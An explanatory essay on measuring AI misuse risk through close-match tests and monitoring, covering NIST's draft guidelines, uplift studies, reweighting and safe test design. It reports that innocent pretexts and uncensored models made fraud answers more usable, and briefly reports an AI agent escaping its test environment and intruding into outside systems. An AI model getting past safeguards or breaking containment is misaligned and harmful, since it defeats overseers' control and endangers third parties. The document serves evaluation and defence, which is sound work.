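# Close-match evaluation of AI misuse: testing on real misuse tasks and monitoring real misuse

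## What a close match is and what it can show

A close-match evaluation measures the misuse of an AI model either by setting the model essentially the tasks that a malicious actor would set it, or by observing misuse that is already happening. The term comes from a table in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), voluntary draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly for developers of large general-purpose AI models. NIST gives two examples of a close match. One is an authorised attempt to compromise a real IT system, which the system's owner has permitted within agreed limits. The other is monitoring the real-world impact of synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered.

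Most tests of dangerous capabilities use stand-ins such as exam questions, puzzles or harmless exercises. NIST warns that a model's performance on one task may not predict its performance on another, even when the two look related, and that inexpensive early benchmarks can suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. A close match removes much of the gap between the test and real misuse. But realistic tests can be dangerous or unethical to run, and people who misuse AI usually try to hide it.

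### Risk, threat profiles and baselines

Misuse risk is the probability that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, combined with the size of that harm. It depends on the model, the motives and resources of malicious actors, the applications that developers build around the model, and society's defences. A model may be excellent at one step of an attack, but the attack can still fail because the attacker lacks equipment, money or a way past existing controls.

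NIST asks developers to begin with threat profiles, which describe who would misuse the model, for which task, in what way, and how harm would follow. For example, a criminal group (the actor) might want to break into company networks (the task), use a model to find weaknesses that its members then exploit themselves (the way), and extort money from the victims (the route to harm). A state intelligence service could use the same capability for espionage, which would need a separate profile. The distinction matters because a test may closely match one profile but not the other. An exercise against a small firm's network may be very close to what the criminal group does but far from what the intelligence service does.

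An evaluator also needs a baseline, which is what the same actor could achieve without the model, using available tools such as search engines, older AI models and ordinary hacking software. The risk a model adds beyond this baseline is called marginal risk, which is what NIST's guidelines apply to. Marginal risk can be small even when the harm is terrible. For instance, actors who already have a professional laboratory may be likely to succeed at certain work with or without a model's help.

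The usual way to measure such an addition is an uplift study. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from an industry body, describes the typical design, in which one group has an AI model and a control group is limited to other resources, such as web search. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference between their results gives an indication of marginal risk. If 60% of the first group succeed, that suggests the model added a lot when only 10% of the control group succeed, but little when 55% do.

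### Five relationships between a measurement and real misuse

Close match is one of five relationships NIST identifies between the task an evaluator measures and the misuse the evaluator is worried about.

| Relationship | An example from NIST | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to compromise a real IT system | Evidence about the misuse task itself |
| Safe proxy | Measuring how well a model helps a person make a safe biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one | Evidence about the misuse task, provided the change removed only the danger |
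| Subtask | Asking a model to identify and fix a simple flaw in a piece of malware | Mainly reassurance: failure at a needed step suggests failure at the whole |
| Similar capabilities | Studying the benign use of models in real biology laboratories | Rough evidence, as good as the similarity between the tasks |
| Simpler task | Asking a model to find security flaws in short snippets of code | Mainly reassurance: failure suggests failure at the harder task |

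A safe proxy is a harmful task changed to remove the danger while still requiring the same capabilities. It is useful only if the required capabilities do match, because an evaluator will overestimate the model's ability to do the harmful task if the proxy is easier, and underestimate it if the proxy is harder.

A model's failure on a subtask or simpler task shows more than its success. Harm to the public often requires an actor to complete a whole chain of tasks, so a model that fails at one hard task probably cannot carry the actor through the chain, though the actor may get past that task with another tool or person. Success at the same task shows much less, because the rest of the chain remains untested. Simpler tasks have also become less useful as models have improved, because a test that every model passes cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them. NIST observed in 2025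 that simpler tasks in chemistry and biology often had limited use, since the leading models already matched human experts on them.

The top row of the five is not always the best choice for an evaluator. For chemical and biological risks, NIST considers close-match laboratory work typically the most reliable evidence of what a model can do, but it advises using safe proxies when the task is to synthesize a dangerous agent. Close-match tests are easier to run safely in computing, because evaluators can have a model attack real or realistic systems in isolation, where a successful attack injures nobody. The distinction between a close match and a safe proxy is less clear than the table implies. An isolated replica of a company network could be a close match or a very good safe proxy, depending on what the isolation removes, such as the staff who would have noticed the intruder.

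### One row, two measurements

NIST's description of a close match covers either testing on tasks from "essentially the same distribution" that a malicious actor would use or monitoring real-world misuse. The two presumably share a row because neither requires the evaluator to infer real misuse from proxy tasks. They differ in most other respects, including their sources of error.

In testing, the target distribution is the mix of tasks, victims, tools and conditions that real malicious actors would meet, including how often each occurs. A tester picks cases and hopes that they resemble this mix. The external validity of the results, meaning how far they hold in the real situation, depends on that resemblance, which the tester has to demonstrate. Someone who monitors misuse observes real actors, victims and methods, so they don't need to demonstrate resemblance, but they do need to ask how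 much of the misuse they can see.

A simple product makes the difference plainer:

expected harm = attempts × success per attempt × harm per success

The last two terms are averages, the first over the attempts that actors make and the second over the attempts that succeed. The product does not appear in this form in AI 800-1, but it fits the way NIST treats cyber misuse, where a model can raise risk through automation, attainment or accessibility. Automation lets the same attackers carry out more attacks, and accessibility lets more people attack, so both increase the number of attempts. Attainment increases success per attempt, for example through more sophisticated techniques.

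A test estimates the success rate per attempt under conditions the tester has chosen. These include the skill of the person using the model, the time and computing budget, the target's defences, and whether the model's safeguards are switched on. Changing any of them may change the estimate. The test doesn't measure how many people would make an attempt, and it usually provides little information about how much each success would harm its victims. For example, if a model succeeds in 30% of authorised attacks on a fair sample of company networks, there could still be anywhere from ten to ten thousand criminal attempts a year.

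The tester must also fix what counts as an attempt. In some kinds of misuse an actor can try again and again at little cost, as when debugging an attack against a copy of the target on the actor's own machine. Against a closely watched remote system, one clumsy try may end the operation. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and twenty tries, this comes to about 64%. The same measured success rate therefore describes a feeble tool in one threat profile and a serious one in another. (Real tries are seldom independent, because a model that fails once for lack of knowledge tends to fail again, so the formula will often give too high a figure.)

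Monitoring instead picks up the detected part of what the whole chain produces, which combines the effects of attempts, success and harm. If a monitor counts 20 successful frauds in a month, there may have been 1,000 attempts, of which 5% succeeded, and the monitor caught 40% of the 50 successes. Or there may have been 500 attempts, of which 4% succeeded, and the monitor caught all 20. The count is the same in both cases, but the true number of frauds is two and a half times higher in the first. A fall in the count from one month to the next could likewise mean that fewer people tried, that they failed more often, or that they hid better.

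An evaluator also cannot treat the terms of the product as independent. NIST notes that when attacks become cheaper, each additional target may be harder to compromise than the average earlier one, which limits the harm, but the lower price may also attract new attackers, which increases it. A higher success rate per attempt in a test therefore does not by itself show an equal rise in harm.

### Absolute and relative conclusions

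The same table in AI 800-1 has a separate heading for the kind of conclusion a measurement allows. An absolute conclusion is about how well a model performs a task that is representative of real-world risk. NIST says that if a model finds weaknesses in real software and then creates and executes working attacks on them, this may be direct evidence that it is useful for automating an offensive task. A relative conclusion is only about how a model compares with another model or with people. NIST's example is a comparison of two models on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The puzzles are smaller and simpler than real targets, and their designers meant them to be solvable and entertaining, so a score of 70% does not translate directly into success at breaking into real systems.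 But if a new model scores well below one already in public use, that is some evidence that the new model is no more dangerous.

An absolute conclusion depends on the task being representative. A close match is one way to make it so, but other tasks can also support absolute conclusions, not just relative ones. One of NIST's examples of absolute performance is a study in which novices use a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols similar to those that a biological weapon would require. Nobody in the study makes a weapon or works from the task distribution of someone who would, so under the five relationships, the task is a safe proxy, a subtask or a task with similar capabilities. NIST still allows that the results may be direct evidence of the model's usefulness in a malicious workflow.

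A close match also does not guarantee an absolute conclusion. A single authorised break-in at one company is about as close a match as possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model would succeed elsewhere. Even an absolute conclusion covers only performance, meaning the success rate per attempt at the task in question. It does not establish how many attempts there would be or how much harm each success would do.

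Relative evidence about one model can sometimes support an absolute conclusion when it is combined with absolute evidence about another. NIST describes a developer whose model B scores significantly lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting than model A, which has already been through laboratory uplift studies. The developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable without running a laboratory study of B. This saves money and is often sensible, but the lower score alone is not enough. In NIST's example, A did provide sufficient uplift for the dangerous task, so B could be worse than A and still provide enough. The argument is much safer when the laboratory studies found that A itself was of little help.

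### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort the evidence by the question it answers, whereas NIST sorts it by resemblance to misuse. Their framework has three stages for judging how likely someone is to use an AI system for a given malicious purpose. Plausibility is whether the system can do the task even once, and evaluators mostly investigate it by red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries. Performance is how well the system does the task, including quality, robustness, cost and improvement over other methods. Observed use is whether people use the system this way in practice, and the evidence comes from companies' trust and safety teams, journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases.

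Monitoring real misuse belongs to the observed-use stage. Authorised tests can belong to either of the other two stages. The first successful intrusion establishes plausibility, and a series of attempts on a fair sample of systems measures performance. The stage does not determine how closely a test matches real misuse. For example, a multiple-choice benchmark also measures performance but is far from a close match.

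In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, a tool's performance is a clue to how likely it is to be misused, because a bad actor is more likely to take up a tool that works well and cheaply. The product of attempts, success and harm leaves out this effect of success per attempt on the number of attempts. A test result therefore gives some weak evidence of how many people will try. The strength of that evidence depends on the actors' skills, resources and intentions, which outsiders can seldom establish.

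Both testing and monitoring have limits. When a model fails a test, the result may reflect the tester's prompts more than the model's ability, since better wording, extra tools or the chance to retry can bring out capabilities that nobody had seen. Monitoring is subject to selection effects because people try to hide misuse. Investigators probably see more of the careless users than the competent ones, and an absence of known cases is poor evidence that there are none. The two methods can still correct each other. Real cases show testers which uses to look for, and this matters because a developer can only test for misuse that someone has thought of.

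### The standing of the NIST draft

AI 800-1 is still a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for it, published the first version in July 2024. According to NIST's announcement of 15 January 2025, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute added the measurement table in the second draft, after comments from more than 70 experts. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends there, with no final version. NIST's list of announcements for the institute and its successor runs into 2026, and its latest entry on AI 800-1 is also the second draft.

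The institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had by then directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

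The centre has meanwhile covered parts of the subject in other documents. In March 2026 NIST published a study of the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment, which is relevant to the monitoring half of the close-match row. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comment on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the new official abbreviation. Anyone who relies on the five relationships should cite them as the second public draft of January 2025. NIST cautioned that the characteristics in the table would probably change as the science of measuring risk developed.

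## Checking that the test tasks match real misuse

An evaluator has to describe the target distribution in enough detail for others to disagree with the description before calling a test a close match. They can then compare the test with that description and work out how much the remaining differences could change the result.

### Specifying the target distribution

The description starts from a threat profile. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its profiles from a threat actor, a method of attack and a target. One example is a non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This identifies the threat but is far too vague to design a test from, since the non-expert might have one afternoon and a free chatbot, or six months and a budget for paid tools. The evaluator should settle eight things before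 choosing any test cases.

| What to specify | Evidence that can settle it | Sign of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's skill and budget | Court files, prices of criminal services, expert judgement | The tester corrects mistakes the actor would miss, or spends more than the crime would earn |
| Task | Case files, threat intelligence on each stage of an attack | Steps that recur in real cases have no counterpart in the test |
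| Victim or target | Victim reports, insurance claims, surveys of the software organisations run | The test targets are better or worse maintained than those in the case files |
| Tools | Investigators' records of the software that attackers used | Success changes sharply when the tester adds a common tool |
| Safeguards in force | AI providers' misuse reports, surveys of models that circulate without safeguards | The model refuses the test prompts, but real actors word theirs differently or use another model |
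| Defences | Incident reports, interviews with defenders | The attack sets off alarms that nobody in the test is watching |
| Number of attempts | Server logs, lock-out rules, case files | The tester allows twenty tries where a real account locks after three |
| Criterion of success | Records of losses, investigators' judgement | The test counts a reply to an email, but real victims lose money only at a later stage |

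Case files are usually the most detailed evidence, but they arrive late and cover only criminals who were caught. Threat intelligence (reports on current attackers from security companies and agencies) is more recent but limited to what those organisations can see. Expert judgement can fill the gaps, and the evaluator should mark those entries as judgement.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) bases its task mix on records. It draws a set of representative attack chains from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security company Mandiant. It then looks for the stages that slow attackers down, where help from a model would matter most. Such records show where attackers have tried AI so far, which may not be where a better model would help them.

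The entries for task and target need to be more specific than a label like "finding software vulnerabilities". NIST points out that finding common flaws in web applications and finding flaws in a hardened operating system fall under the same general skill but differ greatly in difficulty and impact. A model's skill at finding memory errors may also be weak evidence of its skill at finding design flaws in login systems.

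Real attackers are hard to imitate because, as Goemans and colleagues note, study participants may not share their motives and practical constraints. They also recommend matching the evaluators' effort to the attacker. Limited work on prompts and tools may be enough when the concern is an unskilled criminal, but a sophisticated attacker calls for the best techniques available. A developer that wants to release a model also has a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, so it makes sense to fix the task mix and have an outsider review it before anyone sees results.

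The evaluator should finish with a short list of task types, each with an estimated share of real misuse and a range around that estimate.

### How far a different mix can move the result

The list makes it possible to calculate what a mismatch does to the success rate. Suppose that each task type has a success rate between 0 and 1, and that this rate is the same in the test as in reality. Then:

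test rate = sum over types of (test share × success)

real rate = sum over types of (real share × success)

real rate − test rate = sum over types of (real share − test share) × success

The shares of the task types add up to 1 in both the test and reality, so if some types are more common in reality, the others must be less common by the same total amount. This amount is the total variation distance between the two mixes. The real success rate exceeds the test rate by the most when the model always succeeds at the types that are more common in reality and always fails at the others. The gap then equals the total variation distance. The same reasoning applies when the test rate is higher, so the gap is never larger than this distance in either direction.

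Take a test of attacks on two kinds of computer system:

| Target | Share of test | Share of real attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Hardened | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The test average is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. Reweighting replaces the test shares with the real ones and gives 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The total variation distance is 30 percentage points, because weak targets are 30 points more common in real misuse than in the test. The two averages differ by 12 points, well below the 30-point maximum that this distance allows, because success rates on the two kinds of target differ by 40 points and the maximum assumes a difference of 100.

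The bound is useful mainly to readers who have only the overall figure. From the 26% and the distance between the mixes, they can conclude only that the real rate is between 0% and 56%. If they know the two mixes, the range narrows to between 13% and 45.5%. If they also know the success rate for each kind of target, they can calculate the 38% themselves, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish results by task type. Readers can then also see how much the result depends on the estimated shares. If weak targets make up between 60% and 80% of real attacks, the reweighted figure is between 34% and 42%.

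Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. With 40 attempts on weak targets and 60 on hardened ones, the standard error is about 4 points for the test average but about 6 for the reweighted figure, because the 40 attempts now carry 70% of the weight. The noise increases further when a type is common in reality but rare in the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) reweights by the ratio of a type's real share to its test share, and its method requires this ratio to be known and to stay below a fixed limit. A tester who can sample from the real mix can guarantee such a limit. For instance, if half of all test cases come from the real mix, no case needs a weight above 2.

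It is easy to overlook the assumption that each kind of target has the same success rate in the test as in real misuse. The bound comes from domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning that studies how a system trained in one setting performs in another. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the bound's tightness depends on both the distance between the mixes and how far the correct answers differ between the settings. The equivalent of the second factor here is a weak target that behaves differently in the test than in reality. If staff at real organisations notice some intrusions that nobody in the test was watching for, success on weak targets might be 35% instead of 50%. The real overall rate would then be about 28%, not the reweighted 38%, even though the shares were right.

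Splitting tasks into finer types makes the assumption more plausible, because the targets within each type are more alike. But it leaves fewer cases per type, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) repeats an old warning that total variation distance is hard to estimate from limited samples. With hundreds of types and a few dozen case files, two samples from the same mix would look very different. It is usually better to use a handful of types, chosen because success is likely to vary between them.

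### Task types the test never included

Reweighting can't account for a task type that the test left out, because there are no attempts from which to estimate its success rate. Suppose that 20% of real attacks begin by deceiving an employee, which the test never tried, and that the other 80% divide between weak and hardened targets as before. The tested types contribute 0.8 × 38%, or about 30%. The untested type could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the real rate is between 30% and 50%, and more attempts at the tested types won't narrow that range.

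Epidemiologists have the same problem when they apply a trial's results to other patients. *Using methods to extend inferences to specific target populations* (2025) lists three conditions for doing this. One of them, positivity, requires that every relevant kind of patient in the target population had some chance of being in the trial.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which all the harm comes from requests that make up nearly all real use but that a test almost never includes. A test with no harmful results then sets no useful limit on the real rate of harm. A clean result supports a claim about real use only if the evaluator also assumes how the mix of requests in the test relates to the mix in real use.

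Kaur also compared the prompts in two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are far from real misuse. Checking that would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

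An evaluator can at least estimate how much is missing from the evidence. A method published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of cases. If 300 case files contain 15 task types that appear only once, there is roughly a 5% chance that the next file will contain a new type. Li and colleagues have extended this idea to new kinds of failure in AI systems, and their version stays valid when testers check the figure repeatedly and stop once it is low enough. In their experiments on records of coding agents, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. For case files, the estimate covers only misuse that would reach the same files, so it leaves out methods that nobody detects.

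### Repeated attempts

All of these figures are for a single attempt, but many actors can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 2% chance per attempt therefore gives about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

This figure can change a great deal if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over targets: one target in ten has a flaw that the model exploits in 20% of attempts, and the model can do nothing against the others. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target then have only about a 10% chance of any success, because nine targets in ten lack the flaw. One attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen targets still has an 87% chance of at least one success. The specification therefore has to include whether the attempts are on one target or many.

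Attempts are also dependent when either side learns from them. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, while a defender who notices early failures may block later attempts. The most reliable approach is to give the model the permitted number of attempts on each of many targets and count the targets where at least one attempt succeeded. Extra attempts also help little if the actor can't recognise a success. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack on a copy of some software has worked, but a novice may be unable to pick the one correct set of instructions out of a hundred plausible ones.

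Dependence between attempts also affects the margin of error. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten attempts on each of 50 targets and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 attempts carry about as much information as 263 independent ones. If a tester adjusts each attempt based on the previous one, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

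### A fraud study built with law enforcement

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute settled much of their specification through workshops with law enforcement and policy experts. The experts reviewed the stages of each crime, the choice of scenarios, the actor profiles, the wording of the prompts and the rubrics for grading the answers.

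The scenarios were romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each came in three versions, for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. The prompts covered six stages of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims, with two prompts at each stage. One set of prompts stated a criminal purpose, and another asked for the same information under an innocent pretext. Testing 14 models produced 20,088 evaluations. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 6, and it agreed with human experts on actionability slightly less than the experts agreed with one another.

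The actionability score measures whether an answer contains material a criminal could use. Most responses (88.5%) scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% scored 4 or higher, meaning the material was ready to use.

The tasks are close to real cases, but the outcome measure is not, because the study grades text and has no victims. A false dating profile can therefore score well even if no one would have believed it. The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real criminal could rephrase a request after a refusal. Much reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video, which the study did not cover.

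The 88.5% is also an average over a mix of models and wordings that the researchers chose. Only two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of these two models' answers scored 4 or higher on actionability. The innocent pretext raised predicted actionability by 0.86 points on average. Criminals can presumably find out which models and wordings work, so they probably use uncensored models and innocent pretexts more often than the study did. If they all used the uncensored models, the share of ready-to-use answers would be about four times the study's average. But incident reports rarely name the model, so nobody yet knows how to weight the mix correctly.

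The study provides weaker evidence about marginal risk. On its second scale, information access, experts rated whether an answer went beyond what a web search would provide, and 67.5% of responses scored 1 or 2. The experts had to judge what a search would have found, because no control group ran one. The summary in the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* equates the risk from most answers with that from a basic internet search, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The percentages also describe models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

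### The argument that capability tests miss the risk

Some critics think better test tasks would not solve the main problem. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a high score on a capability test does not by itself show a high risk. They start from the usual three parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard but only partly estimates its frequency. The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model, which depends on costs, the scope for more attacks, ease of use and the ability to evade defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the model and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

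Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, where attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell suddenly that spring, apparently because a provider of free web domains had shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had limited attackers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are may not measure how much the model helps these scammers.

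Lukošiūtė and Swanda then ran their own test, using 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot in the middle of an operation. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. The same models had complied with only 8% to 34% of the blunt requests in a well-known benchmark, such as a request for instructions on hacking into someone's accounts. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

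The central claim is right, and it also applies to close-match tests, which don't show how many people will attempt misuse. The contrast in compliance rates is good evidence that a test's wording can determine its result.

The phishing evidence is weaker. A count of reported attacks doesn't show who or what wrote the emails, and it could stay flat while each attack became more successful or more costly to its victims. The figures also stop in 2024. Herley's reasoning depends on the effort of corresponding with people who reply but never pay. If a model handles the correspondence, scammers have less reason to put those people off. The moderate rating is a judgement about adoption and impact, neither of which was measured. It applies to GPT-4-generation models, and the same paper describes a much more accurate model without safeguards as more worrying.

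Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Both points seem right to me, within limits, and they are compatible as long as evaluators present a capability score only as a measure of capability.

Other researchers have tried to estimate what capability tests leave out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes risk models that combine the number of actors, how often they attack, the probability of success and the resulting harm. The baseline values come from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. To estimate how AI changes these values, the researchers consulted nine cybersecurity experts on one scenario and experimented with language models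 as estimators to cover more scenarios. The models therefore account for adoption, but the estimates of it are mostly informed opinion.

### Why a match decays

Even test tasks that match real misuse well will become outdated, because actors change what they do once a model is available, and case files from before its release can't include those changes. NIST notes that some targets currently earn attackers too little to justify an expert's time, and that cheap automation could make them worth attacking. People with less skill may join in, and experienced attackers may hand routine work to the model and concentrate on the steps it does badly. Defenders also respond, and attackers then adapt to the new defences.

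In the example of weak and hardened systems, suppose that automation draws attackers towards easy targets, and the share of real attacks aimed at weak systems rises from 70% to 90%. The expected success rate rises from 38% to 46%, even though the model hasn't changed. If the owners of weak systems improve their defences instead, and real attacks become evenly split between weak and hardened systems, the rate falls to 30%. An evaluator who has kept the results for each type of system can recalculate the rate in either case without running the test again.

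Evaluators need to run new tests when the success rates themselves change or when a new kind of attack appears that was absent from the original test, because reweighting can't correct for either. Success rates can change after a release as many people experiment with a model and build better tools around it, which NIST says evaluators cannot realistically reproduce in a test of limited length.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that specifying a mathematical distribution does not establish that future interactions will follow it. An evaluator should therefore date the specification and list what would trigger a review, such as threat reports describing a new way of using the model, the removal of a safeguard, or the release of a comparable model without safeguards. NIST also recommends comparing test results with what people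 do with similar models already in use, which can reveal a mismatch that the original evidence missed.

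## Deciding whether the test is safe and lawful

The more closely a test resembles real misuse, the more of the same harm and legal risk it carries. NIST warns that realistic emulation of malicious actors may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical". Its examples are developing a volatile substance, generating intimate images of people without their consent, and harming real people. Evaluators therefore still have to decide whether anyone should run a test, even if it is well matched to real misuse.

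### Five questions to ask in order

| Question | What a "no" requires |
|---|---|
| Can the test succeed without causing harm? | Stop the test before the harmful step, or use a safe proxy |
| Can everyone affected consent? | Recruit people who can, or only observe misuse that is already happening |
| Can the tester contain the effects and reverse them? | Move the test to an isolated copy, or use a safe proxy |
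| Can the tester keep the outputs and results from helping an attacker? | Restrict who sees them; if that isn't enough, use a safe proxy or run no test |
| Does the law permit the test? | Get authorisation, or fall back on a lawful proxy or lawful observation; if there is neither, run no test |

Harm comes first in the table because neither consent nor a licence removes it, and the law comes last because whether the test is lawful depends on its final design. The evaluator starts again from the top after every design change, since solving one problem can create another. For example, moving an attack from a live company network to a copy on rented servers protects the company's customers, but the hosting provider's terms may forbid attack traffic.

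Some tests have no safe stopping point because what they produce is itself harmful, such as an abuse image or a pathogen. Other tests can stop before the harm occurs. For example, a fake login page can record that a volunteer typed a password and then discard the password, so the tester learns whether the deception worked without anyone losing an account.

A test usually affects people other than its participants. The owner of a computer system can permit an attack on it but can't consent for the customers whose records it holds. The tester can often solve this by filling the system with invented records.

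Containment and reversal are separate requirements. A tester can restore a damaged server from a backup, but telling people afterwards that a message was part of an experiment may not undo its effect on their beliefs. Containment is harder when a model chooses its own actions. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and intruded into several outside systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An instruction to stay within the limits is therefore not enough without technical barriers.

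### Outputs and results that could help an attacker

A successful test can produce dangerous material, such as working attack code, a corrected laboratory protocol, or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Before starting, the tester has to decide who may see this material, where to store it and when to delete it.

Published results can also be hazardous. Criminals can use a ranking of models by how well they assist a fraud to choose which one to use, and attackers can learn from a model's failures which steps need help from another tool or person. But publishing results by task type also lets readers reweight them. A reasonable compromise is to publish broad task types and their success rates, and to show the prompts and transcripts only to vetted reviewers. If testers find a fixable flaw, they can delay publication until it is fixed.

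For chemical and biological risks, NIST advises deciding case by case and consulting the government about sensitive findings. It suggests developers might publish their general framework for building threat profiles, broad categories of actor, and the dimensions on which they assessed capability, none of which includes the steps of an attack.

Secrecy makes it easier for an evaluator to change the analysis after seeing the results. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that national AI safety institutes host secure preregistration. Researchers would file their plan before collecting data, independent reviewers would check the method, and only authorised people could read the plan. This would prevent most after-the-fact changes, though the public would have to trust the institute's account of what the plan contained.

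### The questions applied to five cases

| Case | Success without harm? | Consent? | Contained and reversible? | Safe outputs and results? | Lawful? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network, tested for its owner | Yes, if the tester stops at an agreed point | Owner: yes. Customers and staff: not automatically | Yes on an isolated copy, less surely on a live network | Yes, if the owner can fix flaws before publication | Yes, within the permission given | Close match, on a copy if the live network is too risky |
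| Phishing of volunteers | Yes, if the tester discards passwords | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the tester withholds the best messages | Usually, but impersonating a real firm can raise other issues | Close match with a harmless end point |
| Persuasion on a public forum without consent | Depends on the topic | No | No | Mostly | Varies by country and by the forum's rules | Consenting participants on a private forum, or observation |
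| Child sexual abuse imagery | No | No | No | No | No in the US, except for law enforcement; the UK has a power to authorise testers | A weaker proxy, or observation by a hotline |
| Dangerous pathogen | No | No | Not reliably | No | Tightly restricted | Safe biological agent |

The forum case is a real one: researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with unsuspecting Reddit users.

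Each of these design changes makes the result less informative about real misuse. Besides the problem of watchful staff, a copy of a company network may lack the forgotten old machines through which real attackers get in, which makes the attack look harder than it is. Volunteers who have agreed to receive fake messages may be more suspicious than usual, and a test that discards the passwords it captures can't measure how often victims go on to lose money. Participants on a private forum know they are being studied. Observing AI accounts on a public forum avoids this problem, but the observer doesn't control who reads what, and so can't easily separate the effect of a message from other things that change people's minds.

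### What the pathogen and imagery proxies cost

NIST's proxy for the pathogen is a safe biological agent. Directly checking how well it matches the pathogen would mean carrying out the dangerous task, so experts have to compare the two tasks step by step instead. More may have been published about the safe agent, which would make the model look more helpful than it would be to a real attacker. A legitimate laboratory can also order its materials openly, so the study provides little evidence about whether an attacker could obtain them.

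The proxy also leaves the model's safeguards mostly untested, because a model that explains work on a harmless agent may refuse the same question about a dangerous one. An evaluator who needs to measure both capability and safeguards has to test refusals separately, with a way to block or securely store any answer the model gives.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a partial check on proxies. Researchers would score tasks on several dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and test whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Only a proxy that passes could support claims about the dangerous task. Their example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance. This is a low bar, because if success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a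 proxy that only just passes still leaves a typical error of about 17 points (20 × √0.75). The dangerous task may also differ from all the safe ones in a way the dimensions miss.

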